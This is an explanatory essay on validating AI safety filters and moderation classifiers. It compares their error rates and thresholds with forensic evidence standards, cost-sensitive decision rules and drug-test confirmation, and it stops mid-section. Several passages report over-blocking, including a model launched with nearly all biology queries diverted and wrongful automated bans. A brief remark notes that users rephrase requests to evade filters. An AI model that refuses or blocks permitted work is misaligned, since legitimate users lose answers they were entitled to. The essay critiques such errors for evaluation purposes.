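# Validation standards for AI safety filters whose decisions affect users

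## What a safety filter decides and how its errors are counted

A safety filter automatically screens what users send to or receive from an AI model or online platform, and triggers an action when it detects prohibited content or conduct. Engineers also call these systems guardrails. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski compare them to content moderation on social media in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*. Some filters are little more than lists of blocked words. Others compare uploads with a library of known illegal images, and many are now classifiers, smaller AI models that sort text or pictures into permitted and prohibited.

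The results of safety filters affect many people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total can include accounts banned for breaking its rules on supported countries as well as for prohibited content. Validating a filter means gathering evidence that its results are accurate enough for how they are used. The use matters as much as the accuracy because the same flag can lead to a slightly worse answer or to a call to the police.

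### From request to action

Suppose a user uploads a still from a war film to an app that uses the free moderation service of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. OpenAI's guide for developers uses such a still as its example. The image is the input. The moderation model gives it a score between 0 and 1 for each of thirteen categories, such as harassment, self-harm and violence, and this image scores above 0.8 for violence. The service also returns a flag, a yes or no, for each category and for the image as a whole. Developers who want a stricter or laxer standard can set their own threshold on the scores. A threshold of 0.7 for violence would flag this image, but a high enough one would not. The developer then chooses the action, which may be to block the image, send it to a human reviewer or do nothing. OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals and "not as an automatic blocking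 decision".

OpenAI describes a score as the model's confidence. Until someone has compared scores with known answers, a score of 0.8 cannot be taken to mean that four in five images with that score break a rule. A score of 0 can be even more misleading, because it may mean that the image was never tested. Seven of the thirteen categories, including the one for sexual content involving minors, accept only text, and an image sent without text gets 0 in all seven. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and warns that policies built on its scores may need recalibration, so the same threshold may produce different decisions after an upgrade.

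A safety filter can check more than the user expects. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a flag.

Larger systems add steps between the first score and the action. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a first screen that uses little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. For threats of violence, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained human reviewers who read the flagged conversation in context and then find a violation, pass the case up for closer review or dismiss it.

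The actions themselves run, roughly from lightest to heaviest, as follows:

1. Diversion to another model. When a user of Claude Fable 5 asks about virology, toxicology or molecular design, Anthropic's software may hand the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains.
2. Refusal. Anthropic blocks outright any request to Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 that its classifiers flag as an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning. No other model answers instead.
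3. Warning. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced messages that interrupt attempts to find abusive material in ChatGPT and point people toward help. A 24-hour pause comes with the warning, by the account in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material).
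4. Suspension. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when it shows signs of a fixation on violence, and that the company may pause an account after several such endings, as Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported.
5. Ban. Under the policy that OpenAI published in April 2026, a bannable offence can cost a user the account, any other accounts the same person holds, and the chance to open new ones.
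6. Report to an authority. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material. OpenAI also made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter.

Diversion ranks as less harmful than refusal because the user still gets an answer, but that ranking depends on the user knowing about the switch. For Opus 5, Anthropic displays a notice and labels the reply with the model that wrote it. Earlier in the year, *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that even professional testers of Fable 5 could not readily tell which model had answered them. A diversion the user doesn't notice may do more harm than a refusal, since the user goes on to rely on the weaker answer.

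### Three meanings of "wrong"

A complaint about a wrong decision may refer to any of three faults, which have different causes and fixes: the filter misread the content, the rule was wrong or vague, or the software acted on the wrong account.

Discord, a chat platform, had a clear case of misreading in July 2026. Its system compares uploads with known harmful material, and it had matched chessboards, spreadsheets and screenshots of Minecraft inventories. Nobody disputes the rule against such material, but these pictures didn't break it. Discord's chief technology officer, quoted by GMX, said there had been about 200 wrongful bans over grid-like images in one weekend and about 8,000 more since May over other harmless pictures.

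The problem with biology questions on Fable 5 was the rule. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would affect many legitimate users. When a question about a lab result went to the weaker model, the classifier was working as designed. The August revision therefore began with rewriting the rules, followed by retraining, and it cut biology diversions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. The war-film still is a smaller example of the same problem. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines the violence category as content that depicts death, violence or physical injury. The high score is correct under that definition, so if a film-studies app blocks the image, the problem is the app's rule.

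An outsider often can't tell whether a filter misread the content or applied a bad rule. In *Your Own Record Will Not Save You*, Illingworth (2026) describes how TikTok removed his video about a trend of threatening images set outside homes and schools. He thinks the system correctly recognised the threats but wrongly treated a warning about them as an offence. He may well be right, but a cruder misreading would also have got the video removed, and he has no way to find out whether a person ever watched it.

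The nearest recent example of a wrong-account error comes from Google, though it doesn't fit the category exactly. In November 2026 the company disabled the account of a developer named Noah. *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the notice linked his account to multiple others that supposedly broke Google's policies together, and suggested that a bot might have created it. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google later called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and blamed its anti-hijacking systems. The error concerned whose account it was and what it was for, not anything Noah had written.

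Discord's bans belong partly here too, because the software misread images and then also took the wrong action. Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* quotes the company's explanation: a match should only have paused the user's uploads while staff checked the picture, but a bug issued a ban and then stopped it from lifting automatically. (Discord says it has restored everyone, but a community note on its post disputes that.) A better image matcher would have reduced the number of bans without removing the bug, while fixing only the bug would have left thousands of people with needless upload pauses, a much smaller harm but still an error.

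The usual validation test, which runs the filter on items with known answers, catches misreadings well but few other errors. If the answer key follows the same over-broad rule as the filter, the needless blocks caused by that rule are scored as correct. Testing the classifier alone also leaves out the software that pauses and bans accounts.

### Four measures of error

Misreadings, at least, are countable. Take 1,000 items, of which 20 are in fact prohibited, and an invented filter that flags 67 of them:

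| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prohibited | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Permitted | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of this table:

- Prevalence = prohibited items ÷ all items = 20 ÷ 1,000 = 2%.
- Miss rate = prohibited items not flagged ÷ all prohibited items = 2 ÷ 20 = 10%.
- False positive rate = permitted items flagged ÷ all permitted items = 49 ÷ 980 = 5%.
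- Positive predictive value = prohibited items flagged ÷ all flagged items = 18 ÷ 67, or about 27%.

A false positive rate of 5% sounds as though a flag has a 5% chance of being wrong. In this example it has a 73% chance. The false positive rate describes what happens to permitted items, while a user who has just received a flag wants to know about flagged items, and permitted items are so much more numerous that a small share of them swamps the 18 correct hits. Writing *p* for prevalence, *m* for the miss rate and *f* for the false positive rate, the positive predictive value is

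$$\frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m)+(1-p)f}$$

Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. If prohibited items fall from 20 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the filter's false negative rate stays at 10% and its false positive rate at 5%, the positive predictive value drops below 2%. For nine in ten flags to be correct at the original prevalence, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%, or 2 wrong flags among the 980 permitted items. A filter's accuracy on a test set that is half prohibited material is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to how often its flags are correct in ordinary use.

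OpenAI's new image classifier for child sexual abuse material gives a real instance. The company estimated that it would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than the existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Where the old tool flagged 100 images the new one flags 52, with about as many true hits among them, so each flag is about 1.9 times as likely to be right. That agrees with OpenAI's own "about twice". (Machine-learning researchers call this measure precision, and OpenAI (2026) gives its interpretation a separate section in the classifier's model card.)

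Companies that tried the classifier early reported figures that measure different things. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, which is close to a positive predictive value for those flags only. SafetyKit found that the tool detected 90% of cases involving sexualised drawings or animations of children, which implies a 10% miss rate for that kind of material. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, but this isn't an error measure because it depends on what the company chooses to ban people for.

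Appeal figures can also be mistaken for error rates. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received only 52,000 appeals and overturned about 1,700 bans, roughly one for every 850 it imposed. This ratio is not the error rate of its bans, let alone a false positive rate, because wrongly banned users who never appealed are counted as correct decisions.

Raising the threshold usually reduces wrong flags but increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. How many of each to accept depends on the action that follows a flag.

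### When a decision counts

A flag that only sends an item to a reviewer does the user little harm beyond some loss of privacy. For validation, a decision counts once it takes effect without further proof, a company records it against the user, or someone else relies on it.

Diversions and refusals take effect before any human review. The cost to the user is usually small, but Anthropic bills for some requests that its classifiers stop before the model has written anything. Bans can also take effect before human review. In *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reported that Meta's AI moderation was deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake, and that users could often appeal only to more AI.

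Each violation recorded against a user matters because it can add to later penalties. OpenAI may lengthen restrictions after repeated violations and can eventually close the account. Suppose a filter wrongly flags one permitted message in 1,000, and a user sends 1,000 permitted messages. If the errors fall at random, that user has a 63% chance of at least one false flag and an 8% chance of three or more. Real errors probably cluster on people whose ordinary work resembles prohibited use, such as toxicologists and crime novelists. For them, a second flag is only weak evidence that the first was correct.

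Other people rely on these decisions too. In July 2026 OpenAI extended its alerts to tell parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. It has also joined Lantern, a programme through which platforms share signals about child exploitation. A parent, another platform or a police officer who receives such a decision will seldom know the filter's error rates and may treat the decision as established fact.

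Errors in the other direction can be far worse. In June 2025 OpenAI detected activity related to gun violence on a ChatGPT account and banned it, but did not tell the police. Eight months later the account's user killed two relatives at home and then six people at a nearby secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. According to *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, a Korean legal column by 정 (2026), OpenAI says the conversations met its standard for a ban but not its higher standard for a report. The filter had flagged the account, and OpenAI then had to judge what action that justified. The province has since sued the company for failing to notify the authorities, according to *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026). Nobody has yet proved that a report would have prevented the killings.

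Every company that acts on flags has to make that judgement, mostly in cases that never reach the news. To treat users fairly and keep everyone else safe, what must a company know about its filter before it lets a flag lead to a refused answer, a lost account or a police visit?

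## What courts and scientists require of a forensic method

American courts have faced a similar question since at least 1923, when the disputed method was an early lie detector. Later disputes concerned fingerprints, bullets and software. An expert's conclusion could send someone to prison, and neither judge nor jury can check it unaided, so courts examine the method before the jury hears the conclusion. This law does not bind a company that bans a customer, but it is useful here because lawyers, scientists and statisticians have argued for decades about what counts as proof that a method works, and some of their answers are numerical.

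### Daubert and Rule 702

The leading case concerned a drug for morning sickness. Two families sued its maker, Merrell Dow, over birth defects, and the lower courts rejected their experts because the experts' methods lacked "general acceptance" among scientists, the usual test since 1923. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court held that the Federal Rules of Evidence had replaced that test. Trial judges now had to decide for themselves whether the reasoning behind expert testimony was scientifically valid. The Court suggested that they consider:

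- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and journals have published it
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether standards control how people carry it out
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it

The Court meant these factors as a guide, and a judge can still admit evidence from a method that fails one of them. In 1999 the Court extended the judge's duty to cover testimony from engineers and other technical experts.

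Rule 702 sets the test judges use to decide whether to admit expert testimony. Since December 2023, its text has required the party offering an expert to show the court that four things are more likely than not: the testimony will help the jury, it rests on sufficient facts or data, it comes from reliable principles and methods, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case. This "more likely than not" standard, which lawyers call the preponderance standard, already applied before 2023. But Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that many courts and litigants had been treating the four requirements as questions of weight. Under that approach, the jury hears the expert and decides how much to believe. Treating reliability as a question of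 admissibility instead means that the judge excludes an expert who can't show a reliable method.

Whoever wants to use a forensic method must show that it is reliable. At least on paper, a defendant doesn't have to prove that a fingerprint comparison is unreliable to keep it out of evidence.

### How PCAST measured error

Under *Daubert*, judges are to consider a method's error rate, but the decision did not specify how to measure it. In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and engineers that advised the White House, proposed a way to measure it in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. The report covered methods in which an examiner compares features of two samples, such as fingerprints, bite marks or the scratches a gun leaves on a cartridge case.

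PCAST split reliability into two parts. A method has foundational validity if suitable studies show that it is repeatable (the same examiner reaches the same answer again), reproducible (other examiners reach it too) and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner in a particular case was capable of using the method properly, did so, and reported the result without overstating it. A method with foundational validity can still give a wrong result in a particular case, for example if a technician swaps two samples.

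Much of a fingerprint or firearms comparison happens in the examiner's head, so nobody can validate it by inspecting the steps. PCAST therefore recommended black-box studies, in which researchers give many examiners samples whose origin the researchers know, then count the wrong answers without asking how the examiners reached them. PCAST wanted the samples to resemble casework, the examiners not to know the answers, and people with no stake in the result to run the study. It also wanted more than one study, by separate groups.

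The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) found only one suitably designed study of firearms analysis, run by the Ames Laboratory in Iowa in 2014. The researchers fired 25 pistols of the same model and sent cartridge cases to 218 examiners. Each examiner made 15 separate comparisons, ten of them between cases from different guns. In the different-gun comparisons, the examiners correctly ruled out a match 1,421 times, wrongly declared one 22 times and answered "inconclusive" 735 times. PCAST left out the inconclusive answers, reasoning that the evidence used against a defendant is normally a definite conclusion. That gives 22 false matches in 1,443 definite conclusions, or about 1 in 66.

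A repeat of the study would probably not produce exactly 22 errors. PCAST therefore also gave an upper confidence limit, which is the highest true error rate that could plausibly have produced so few mistakes. With *x* errors in *n* comparisons, the 95% limit is the value *u* that satisfies

$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}u^{k}(1-u)^{n-k}=0.05$$

If the true rate were above *u*, a study of this size would turn up *x* or fewer errors less than 5% of the time. For the Ames figures *u* is about 2.2%, or 1 in 46. PCAST made the same calculation for two fingerprint studies, one that the FBI had sponsored and one from the Miami-Dade police:

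| Study | False matches | Definite answers | Observed rate | Upper limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Firearms, Ames | 22 | 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |
| Fingerprints, FBI | 6 | 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Fingerprints, Miami-Dade | 42 | 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |

PCAST wanted fingerprint examiners to tell juries the upper limits on the error rate, which were 1 in 306 in one study and 1 in 18 in the Miami-Dade study. Up to 35 of the 42 Miami-Dade errors may have been clerical, and without them the observed rate falls to 1 in 137. PCAST kept them in its main figure. That seems right for any count meant to describe what happens to people, because a clerical error can also lead to a conviction. Discord's ban bug lay outside the image matcher, so anyone measuring a filter's error rate has to make the same choice about whether to count such errors.

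The limit accounts only for sampling error, and it assumes that every comparison is an independent trial. In the Ames study, five of the 218 examiners made 20 of the 22 errors, which would be unlikely if the comparisons were independent, so the limit of 1 in 46 understates the uncertainty. The average error rate also describes few of the examiners. Most made no false matches, while a defendant whose case went to one of those five would face a much higher risk of one.

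PCAST concluded that fingerprint comparison was foundationally valid, but with a higher false positive rate than many jurors would expect. It thought firearms comparison fell short because there was only one suitable study.

### Objections from prosecutors and from statisticians

The Justice Department, whose prosecutors rely on this evidence, rejected PCAST's advice on admissibility in 2016 and explained why in a formal statement in January 2021. It argued that examiners make these comparisons by visual judgment, whereas PCAST had treated them as a kind of measurement. It also denied that a study must meet all of PCAST's criteria to validate a method, and it objected to applying error rates from study volunteers to casework elsewhere.

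The dispute over the word "measurement" matters little, since a judgement can be right or wrong whatever people call it. The department makes a better point about study design, that several imperfect experiments with different weaknesses can together be more convincing than one that meets every item on a list. Its complaint about volunteers is also fair, but it helps prosecutors less than they might hope, because if study error rates don't describe casework and nobody has measured the rate in casework, the jury has no error rate to consider.

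In *Methodological problems in every black-box study of forensic firearm comparisons* (2024), statisticians including Cuellar and Vanderplas argued that the published studies are too flawed to establish validity, and that the error rates of firearms examiners remain unknown. Examiners volunteer for these studies, and better examiners may be more likely to volunteer. Some drop out or skip comparisons, perhaps the hard ones. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2023) estimated that accounting for missing answers could raise a reported error rate of 0.4% to more than 8%. A larger firearms study, with 173 examiners and 8,640 comparisons, has since found false positive rates of 0.7% for bullets and 0.9% for cartridge cases. It addresses PCAST's complaint that there was only one study, but it also relied on volunteers.

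The most instructive dispute is over the "inconclusive" answers. These are the possible false positive rates from the same Ames results:

| Treatment of the 735 inconclusive answers | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Counted as correct | 22 ÷ 2,178 | 1.0% |
| Left out | 22 ÷ 1,443 | 1.5% |
| Counted as errors | 757 ÷ 2,178 | 34.8% |

Dror and Scurich (2020) argued in *(Mis)use of scientific measurements in forensic science* that "inconclusive" is a mistake when the sample contains enough information for an answer. On their view, an examiner can lower a measured error rate by answering "inconclusive" on every hard comparison in a test, and then declare matches on equally hard ones at work. The opposing argument is that an inconclusive answer does not convict anyone, and that some laboratories forbid examiners to exclude a gun based on fine scratches alone when the make and model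 fit. Since every pistol in the study was the same model, examiners under such a policy couldn't have given the right answer when the guns were different.

So 35% badly overstates the risk of a false accusation. But 1.0% may understate it, because it counts 735 inconclusive answers as correct. Examiners called a third of the different-gun pairs inconclusive but only 11 of the 1,090 same-gun pairs, or 1%, which suggests that many of them could see a difference but wouldn't report one. A study should publish all the counts so that readers can calculate the error rates themselves.

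Courts still mostly admit firearms evidence, with some limits. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court kept the method but limited what examiners could claim from it. The court held, by four votes to three, that an examiner should not have told the jury that bullets came from the defendant's gun, because the studies supported only the weaker statement that the marks were consistent with that gun.

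### Checking the method before the case

In the United States, a forensic method may be used for years before a defendant with enough money challenges it. England and Wales regulate methods earlier, through a statutory code of practice created under the Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021. The code has been in force since October 2023 and applies to police units as well as private laboratories.

The code requires a laboratory to validate a method before using it in casework. The laboratory must write down what users of the result need, assess what could go wrong, and set acceptance criteria before it runs tests and compares the results with those criteria. It must keep a report of the whole process. A laboratory that adopts a method validated elsewhere must still show that it can make the method work itself. For many activities, the code also requires accreditation. A breach does not by itself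 make evidence inadmissible, but a court may take it into account, and the regulator can act against an organisation whose work puts justice at substantial risk.

Fixing the pass mark before seeing the results is a simple safeguard that neither *Daubert* nor Rule 702 requires. But the British code sets no general maximum error rate, so a laboratory could write lenient criteria and meet them. Even so, the British approach is closer to what a filter needs, because almost none of a filter's flags will ever come before a judge.

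### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 governs witnesses, which leaves a gap when software produces the conclusion. An expert who relies on an AI system must defend it under the rule, but a police officer who only ran a facial recognition program may not have to. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes in an abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that no rule squarely stops an officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit.

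Furman's committee proposed to close the gap with a new Rule 707. The 2025 draft applied Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. It exempted simple instruments such as thermometers and scales. The committee's example, according to the law firm Proskauer's summary, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, was an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a doctor had missed something. The committee voted 8 to 1 to publish the draft for comment, with the Justice Department against.

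The public response included two hearings and more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules agenda book, 2026). In a 13-page submission, the Justice Department argued that existing rules are adequate and that the new one "is likely to create problems where few problems currently exist" (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, 2026). One witness testified that a search of the case law had found no example of anyone offering a generative AI's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). Trial lawyers worried that the term "machine-generated" would cover routine location data and surveillance footage. Others expected the cost of technical experts to favour rich litigants.

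Some critics feared that a rule for AI evidence offered without an expert would encourage parties to leave the expert out. WLF's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), a filing from the Washington Legal Foundation, shared the aim of keeping unreliable AI evidence from juries but predicted that the text would let in more of it. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this," which seems right. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association also said that the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases, and a search of published decisions would miss evidence that nobody challenged.

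In May 2026 the committee discussed a redraft that met several of these objections. It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything machine-generated, and defines the term broadly enough to include a safety filter. The party offering the evidence must ordinarily bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances the court may accept other proof, and the draft committee note mentions convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. The other side must get reasonable notice, early enough to have a fair chance to respond.

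For someone validating a filter, the note is more useful than the rule itself. Under the note, judges should ask whether the training data represent the people in the case and whether anyone has validated the system in similar enough circumstances. They should also consider what records the system keeps, whether anyone can reproduce its output, whether independent evaluators have tested it, and how much the opponent has learned about how it works. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the court should usually exclude them, but Furman's committee allows an exception when an expert can describe how developers trained the system and point to validation studies with few errors. This extends PCAST's reasoning to software, since strong black-box results can make up for a missing explanation.

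Lawyers cannot cross-examine a machine about its conclusions, even if it has performed well in testing. The draft note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of large law firms and corporations, wants the committee to examine the cross-examination problem more closely. In *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, it asks whether anyone can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial without an expert there to answer for it.

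The committee did not advance the redraft. It decided to present the text to technology specialists at its autumn meeting, partly to learn whether courts need a rule at all, and agreed that this version would need another round of public comment if it went forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that, even then, the rule was more than three years from taking effect.

Rule 707 remains a draft, and its prospects look poor. The committee met in Boston on October 15 and opened with a panel on deepfakes, according to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026). Bellin's abstract, which appeared the same day, says the federal proposal "did not survive its public comment period". That is true of the 2025 text, but the committee had kept a redraft under study. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching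 toward mothballing" the project. Bellin would extend the hearsay rules, which generally stop a witness from repeating what another person said, to statements by AI.

### What carries over to filters

Of the forensic validation methods, the black-box study applies best to AI filters. A company can give its filter items with known answers, count the false positives and false negatives, and publish the upper limit on each error rate next to the observed rate. A filter is in some ways easier to test than an examiner. The results don't depend on who volunteers or drops out, and a filter can process a million items where a firearms examiner manages fifteen, so a company has little excuse for a small sample. It is harder to find test items that resemble the real requests and responses the deployed system handles.

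Inconclusive results are also a problem for AI filters, many of which send uncertain items to human reviewers. A company can leave those items out of its error rate, as PCAST did with inconclusive forensic results, or count them all as correct, which gives a lower rate. Either may be defensible if the company publishes the counts.

The burden of proof is also relevant to safety filters. Rule 702 requires the party that wants to use a method to show that it works. With safety filters, the burden often falls on the banned user, who has to argue for the account's return without seeing any evidence about the filter that removed it. General acceptance is much weaker evidence for a filter than for a forensic method, because many platforms may use similar classifiers only for their low price.

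The analogy is weaker on volume, because a court usually considers a match after an investigation has pointed to the suspect for other reasons, whereas a filter starts with everybody. At the FBI study's upper limit of 1 in 306, a filter that screened a million permitted messages would wrongly flag about 3,300 of them. Fingerprint searches of tens of millions of people have a similar problem, because they are likely to find somebody whose print looks very close. In 2004 the FBI ran a print from the Madrid train bombings through a database of that size, and its examiners wrongly identified Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, who spent two weeks in custody. The Justice Department's inspector general later attributed the error partly to the unusual similarity of the two prints.

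A trial also has a judge and an opposing side with a reason to look for mistakes, although the opposing side can miss them (a court-appointed expert for Mayfield's defence agreed with the FBI). A filter acts alone, often within a second, so any challenge has to come either in testing before deployment or on appeal after the harm.

People also adapt to filters. Reading the Ames study doesn't change the kind of marks a person's pistol leaves, but someone looking for prohibited material can rephrase a request until it gets through. A filter's measured miss rate therefore starts to go out of date as soon as the filter goes live. The false positive rate should be more stable, since most ordinary users aren't trying to evade the filter, although it will shift when the company updates the model or people start using the model for something new. *Daubert* favours publication and the Rule 707 note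 favours disclosure, but a full description of a filter's workings would help people evade it. Publishing error rates reveals much less, and disputes over access to the code are a separate matter.

The correct answers are also less certain for safety filters. The Ames researchers knew which gun had marked each cartridge case because they had fired it, but nobody can establish in that way whether a violent short story breaks a rule against threats.

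Finally, courts separate the decision to admit evidence from the decision to convict, while a filter tends to merge them. The preponderance standard in Rule 702 governs only whether the jury may hear the evidence. To convict, the jury must find guilt beyond reasonable doubt after considering everything in the case. A filter that bans users automatically uses a single score for both decisions. If a company's filter passed every test in Rule 702, the company could justifiably treat a flag as evidence against a user, but it would still have to decide how much more evidence it needed before closing the account.

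## Deciding how much proof each action needs

How much evidence a company needs depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the example of a bank that can sensibly decline a large card payment even though it is probably genuine, because the bank would lose much more by paying a thief than by annoying an honest customer. Most people would want a court to have stronger evidence than that before convicting anyone.

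### The cost-based threshold

Let *q* be the probability that an item breaks a rule. Let $C_{fp}$ be the cost of acting against a permitted item, and $C_{miss}$ the cost of leaving a prohibited one alone. If the company acts, its expected cost is $(1-q)\,C_{fp}$, because it is wrong with probability $1-q$. If it does nothing, its expected cost is $q\,C_{miss}$. Acting is the cheaper choice when $(1-q)\,C_{fp} < q\,C_{miss}$, which rearranges to

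$$q > \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp}+C_{miss}}$$

This version gives correct decisions a cost of zero. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, show that this doesn't change which decision is best, because the cost of the right decision can be subtracted from the cost of the wrong one. Only the ratio between the costs of the two kinds of error matters, so they need not be in money.

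If answering a prohibited request is 99 times as bad as needlessly refusing a permitted one, the threshold for refusal is 1 ÷ (1 + 99), so the company should refuse whenever the probability of a violation is above 1%. If a wrongful ban is nine times as bad as leaving a violator's account open, the threshold for a ban is 9 ÷ (9 + 1), so the company should ban only when the probability of a violation is above 90%.

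When the two mistakes are equally bad, the formula gives the "more likely than not" standard in Rule 702. William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that punishing an innocent person is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one escape, the formula gives a threshold of 91%.

The formula requires a true probability, which a filter's score may not be. Elkan notes that some classifiers produce scores that are far too close to 0 or 1 but still rank items in roughly the right order. For these classifiers, Ling and Sheng describe a method that uses only the ranking. It tries many thresholds on items with known answers and keeps the best. Scores also need correcting if prevalence differs from the training data. If half of a filter's training material was prohibited, an accurate score of 0.9 becomes, by Elkan's correction,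 a probability of only about 16% where 2% of items are prohibited. That would be enough for the refusal above but far too low for the ban.

### Why one filter can justify a refusal but not a ban

The invented filter from earlier flagged 67 items in 1,000, and 18 of those flags were correct, or 27%. With the same costs as in the two cases, and assuming that each item comes from a different user, the totals are:

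| Action | Cost of acting on all 67 flags | Cost of ignoring them |
|---|---:|---:|
| Refusal | 49 × 1 = 49 | 18 × 99 = 1,782 |
| Ban | 49 × 9 = 441 | 18 × 1 = 18 |

The filter is well worth using for refusals, but a company that banned users based on its flags would do about 24 times as much harm as one that ignored the flags. The filter's error rates are the same in both rows, so it makes little sense to call a filter validated without naming the action.

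The 27% is an average across all flags. Flags that barely clear the threshold will be right less often, and those with the highest scores may be right more than 90% of the time. A company could ban users on the highest scores alone if it had checked that group's accuracy separately. Otherwise it needs more evidence about each flagged item, usually from a second test.

### How workplace drug testing confirms a result

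The American government has used a second test on its own employees for decades. The current rules for urine, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published in the Federal Register (2023), work like this:

1. A collector divides the specimen between two sealed bottles, so that a second laboratory can check the result later if the employee asks.
2. The first laboratory runs an initial test, typically an immunoassay, in which antibodies react to a drug or its by-products. A negative result normally ends the matter.
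3. After a positive, the laboratory runs a confirmatory test on a separate portion. This must use mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass, or something equivalent. The laboratory may report a positive only if both tests are positive.
4. A medical review officer, who is a licensed physician, contacts the employee and asks whether there is a legitimate medical explanation. If the employee produces a valid prescription, the officer reports the result as negative.
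5. The officer reports the verified result to the employing agency.

The second test matters because antibodies also react to the wrong molecules. *Policies and Toxicological Screenings for No Drug Addiction* covers ten years of tests on civil aviation workers, in which laboratories confirmed only 69% of the initial positives. Some common antibiotics caused some of the false positives. *Comparison of Immunoassay Results near Cutoff Values with LC-MS/MS* reports a much lower rate among 110 specimens from people on probation. The initial test was positive for amphetamines in 36 of them, and mass spectrometry confirmed 12. The researchers had picked specimens with at least one result near a cutoff, so a third is not a typical rate, but a second test is most useful for borderline results.

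In the same study, mass spectrometry also found amphetamines in four specimens that the initial test had marked negative. In ordinary use, nobody would have run the second test on those four, so they would have been recorded as negative. A confirmatory test removes false positives, but it can't reduce misses and may add to them, so the first test has to be sensitive.

The second test adds proof by using a method that makes different mistakes, so it doesn't need a higher cutoff. HHS's *Mandatory Guidelines for Federal Workplace Drug Testing Programs* (2026) set the cutoff for the marijuana by-product at 50 nanograms per millilitre in the initial test and 15 in the confirmatory test.

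An older HHS manual for officers who review employee drug tests warns that a positive laboratory result does not automatically make someone an illegal drug user. A patient who takes prescribed oxycodone has oxycodone in their urine, so a more accurate test would still be positive. Policy determines which explanations excuse a positive result. The guidelines accept a prescription but not poppy seeds or secondhand marijuana smoke.

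Transport workers have a separate programme with similar steps. Its rules, in the eCFR's *Medical Review Officers and the Verification Process*, describe the review officer as an independent and impartial "gatekeeper". The officer must normally interview the worker before verifying a positive result, and must not profit from the employer's choice of laboratory. The employer isn't supposed to learn of the result until the officer has verified it, unless the employer has a waiver for a stand-down policy. Even then, the officer may not name the drug. Withholding unverified results protects workers, because an employer might remember a false alarm even after the officer had cleared it.

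### Roadside and evidential breath tests

British drink-driving law also uses two tests, but the first one has heavier consequences. As the High Court explained in *The Director of Public Prosecutions v Vince & Ors* (2016), a roadside breath test only indicates that a driver is probably over the limit. Specimens the driver gives later on an approved machine at a police station establish the offence.

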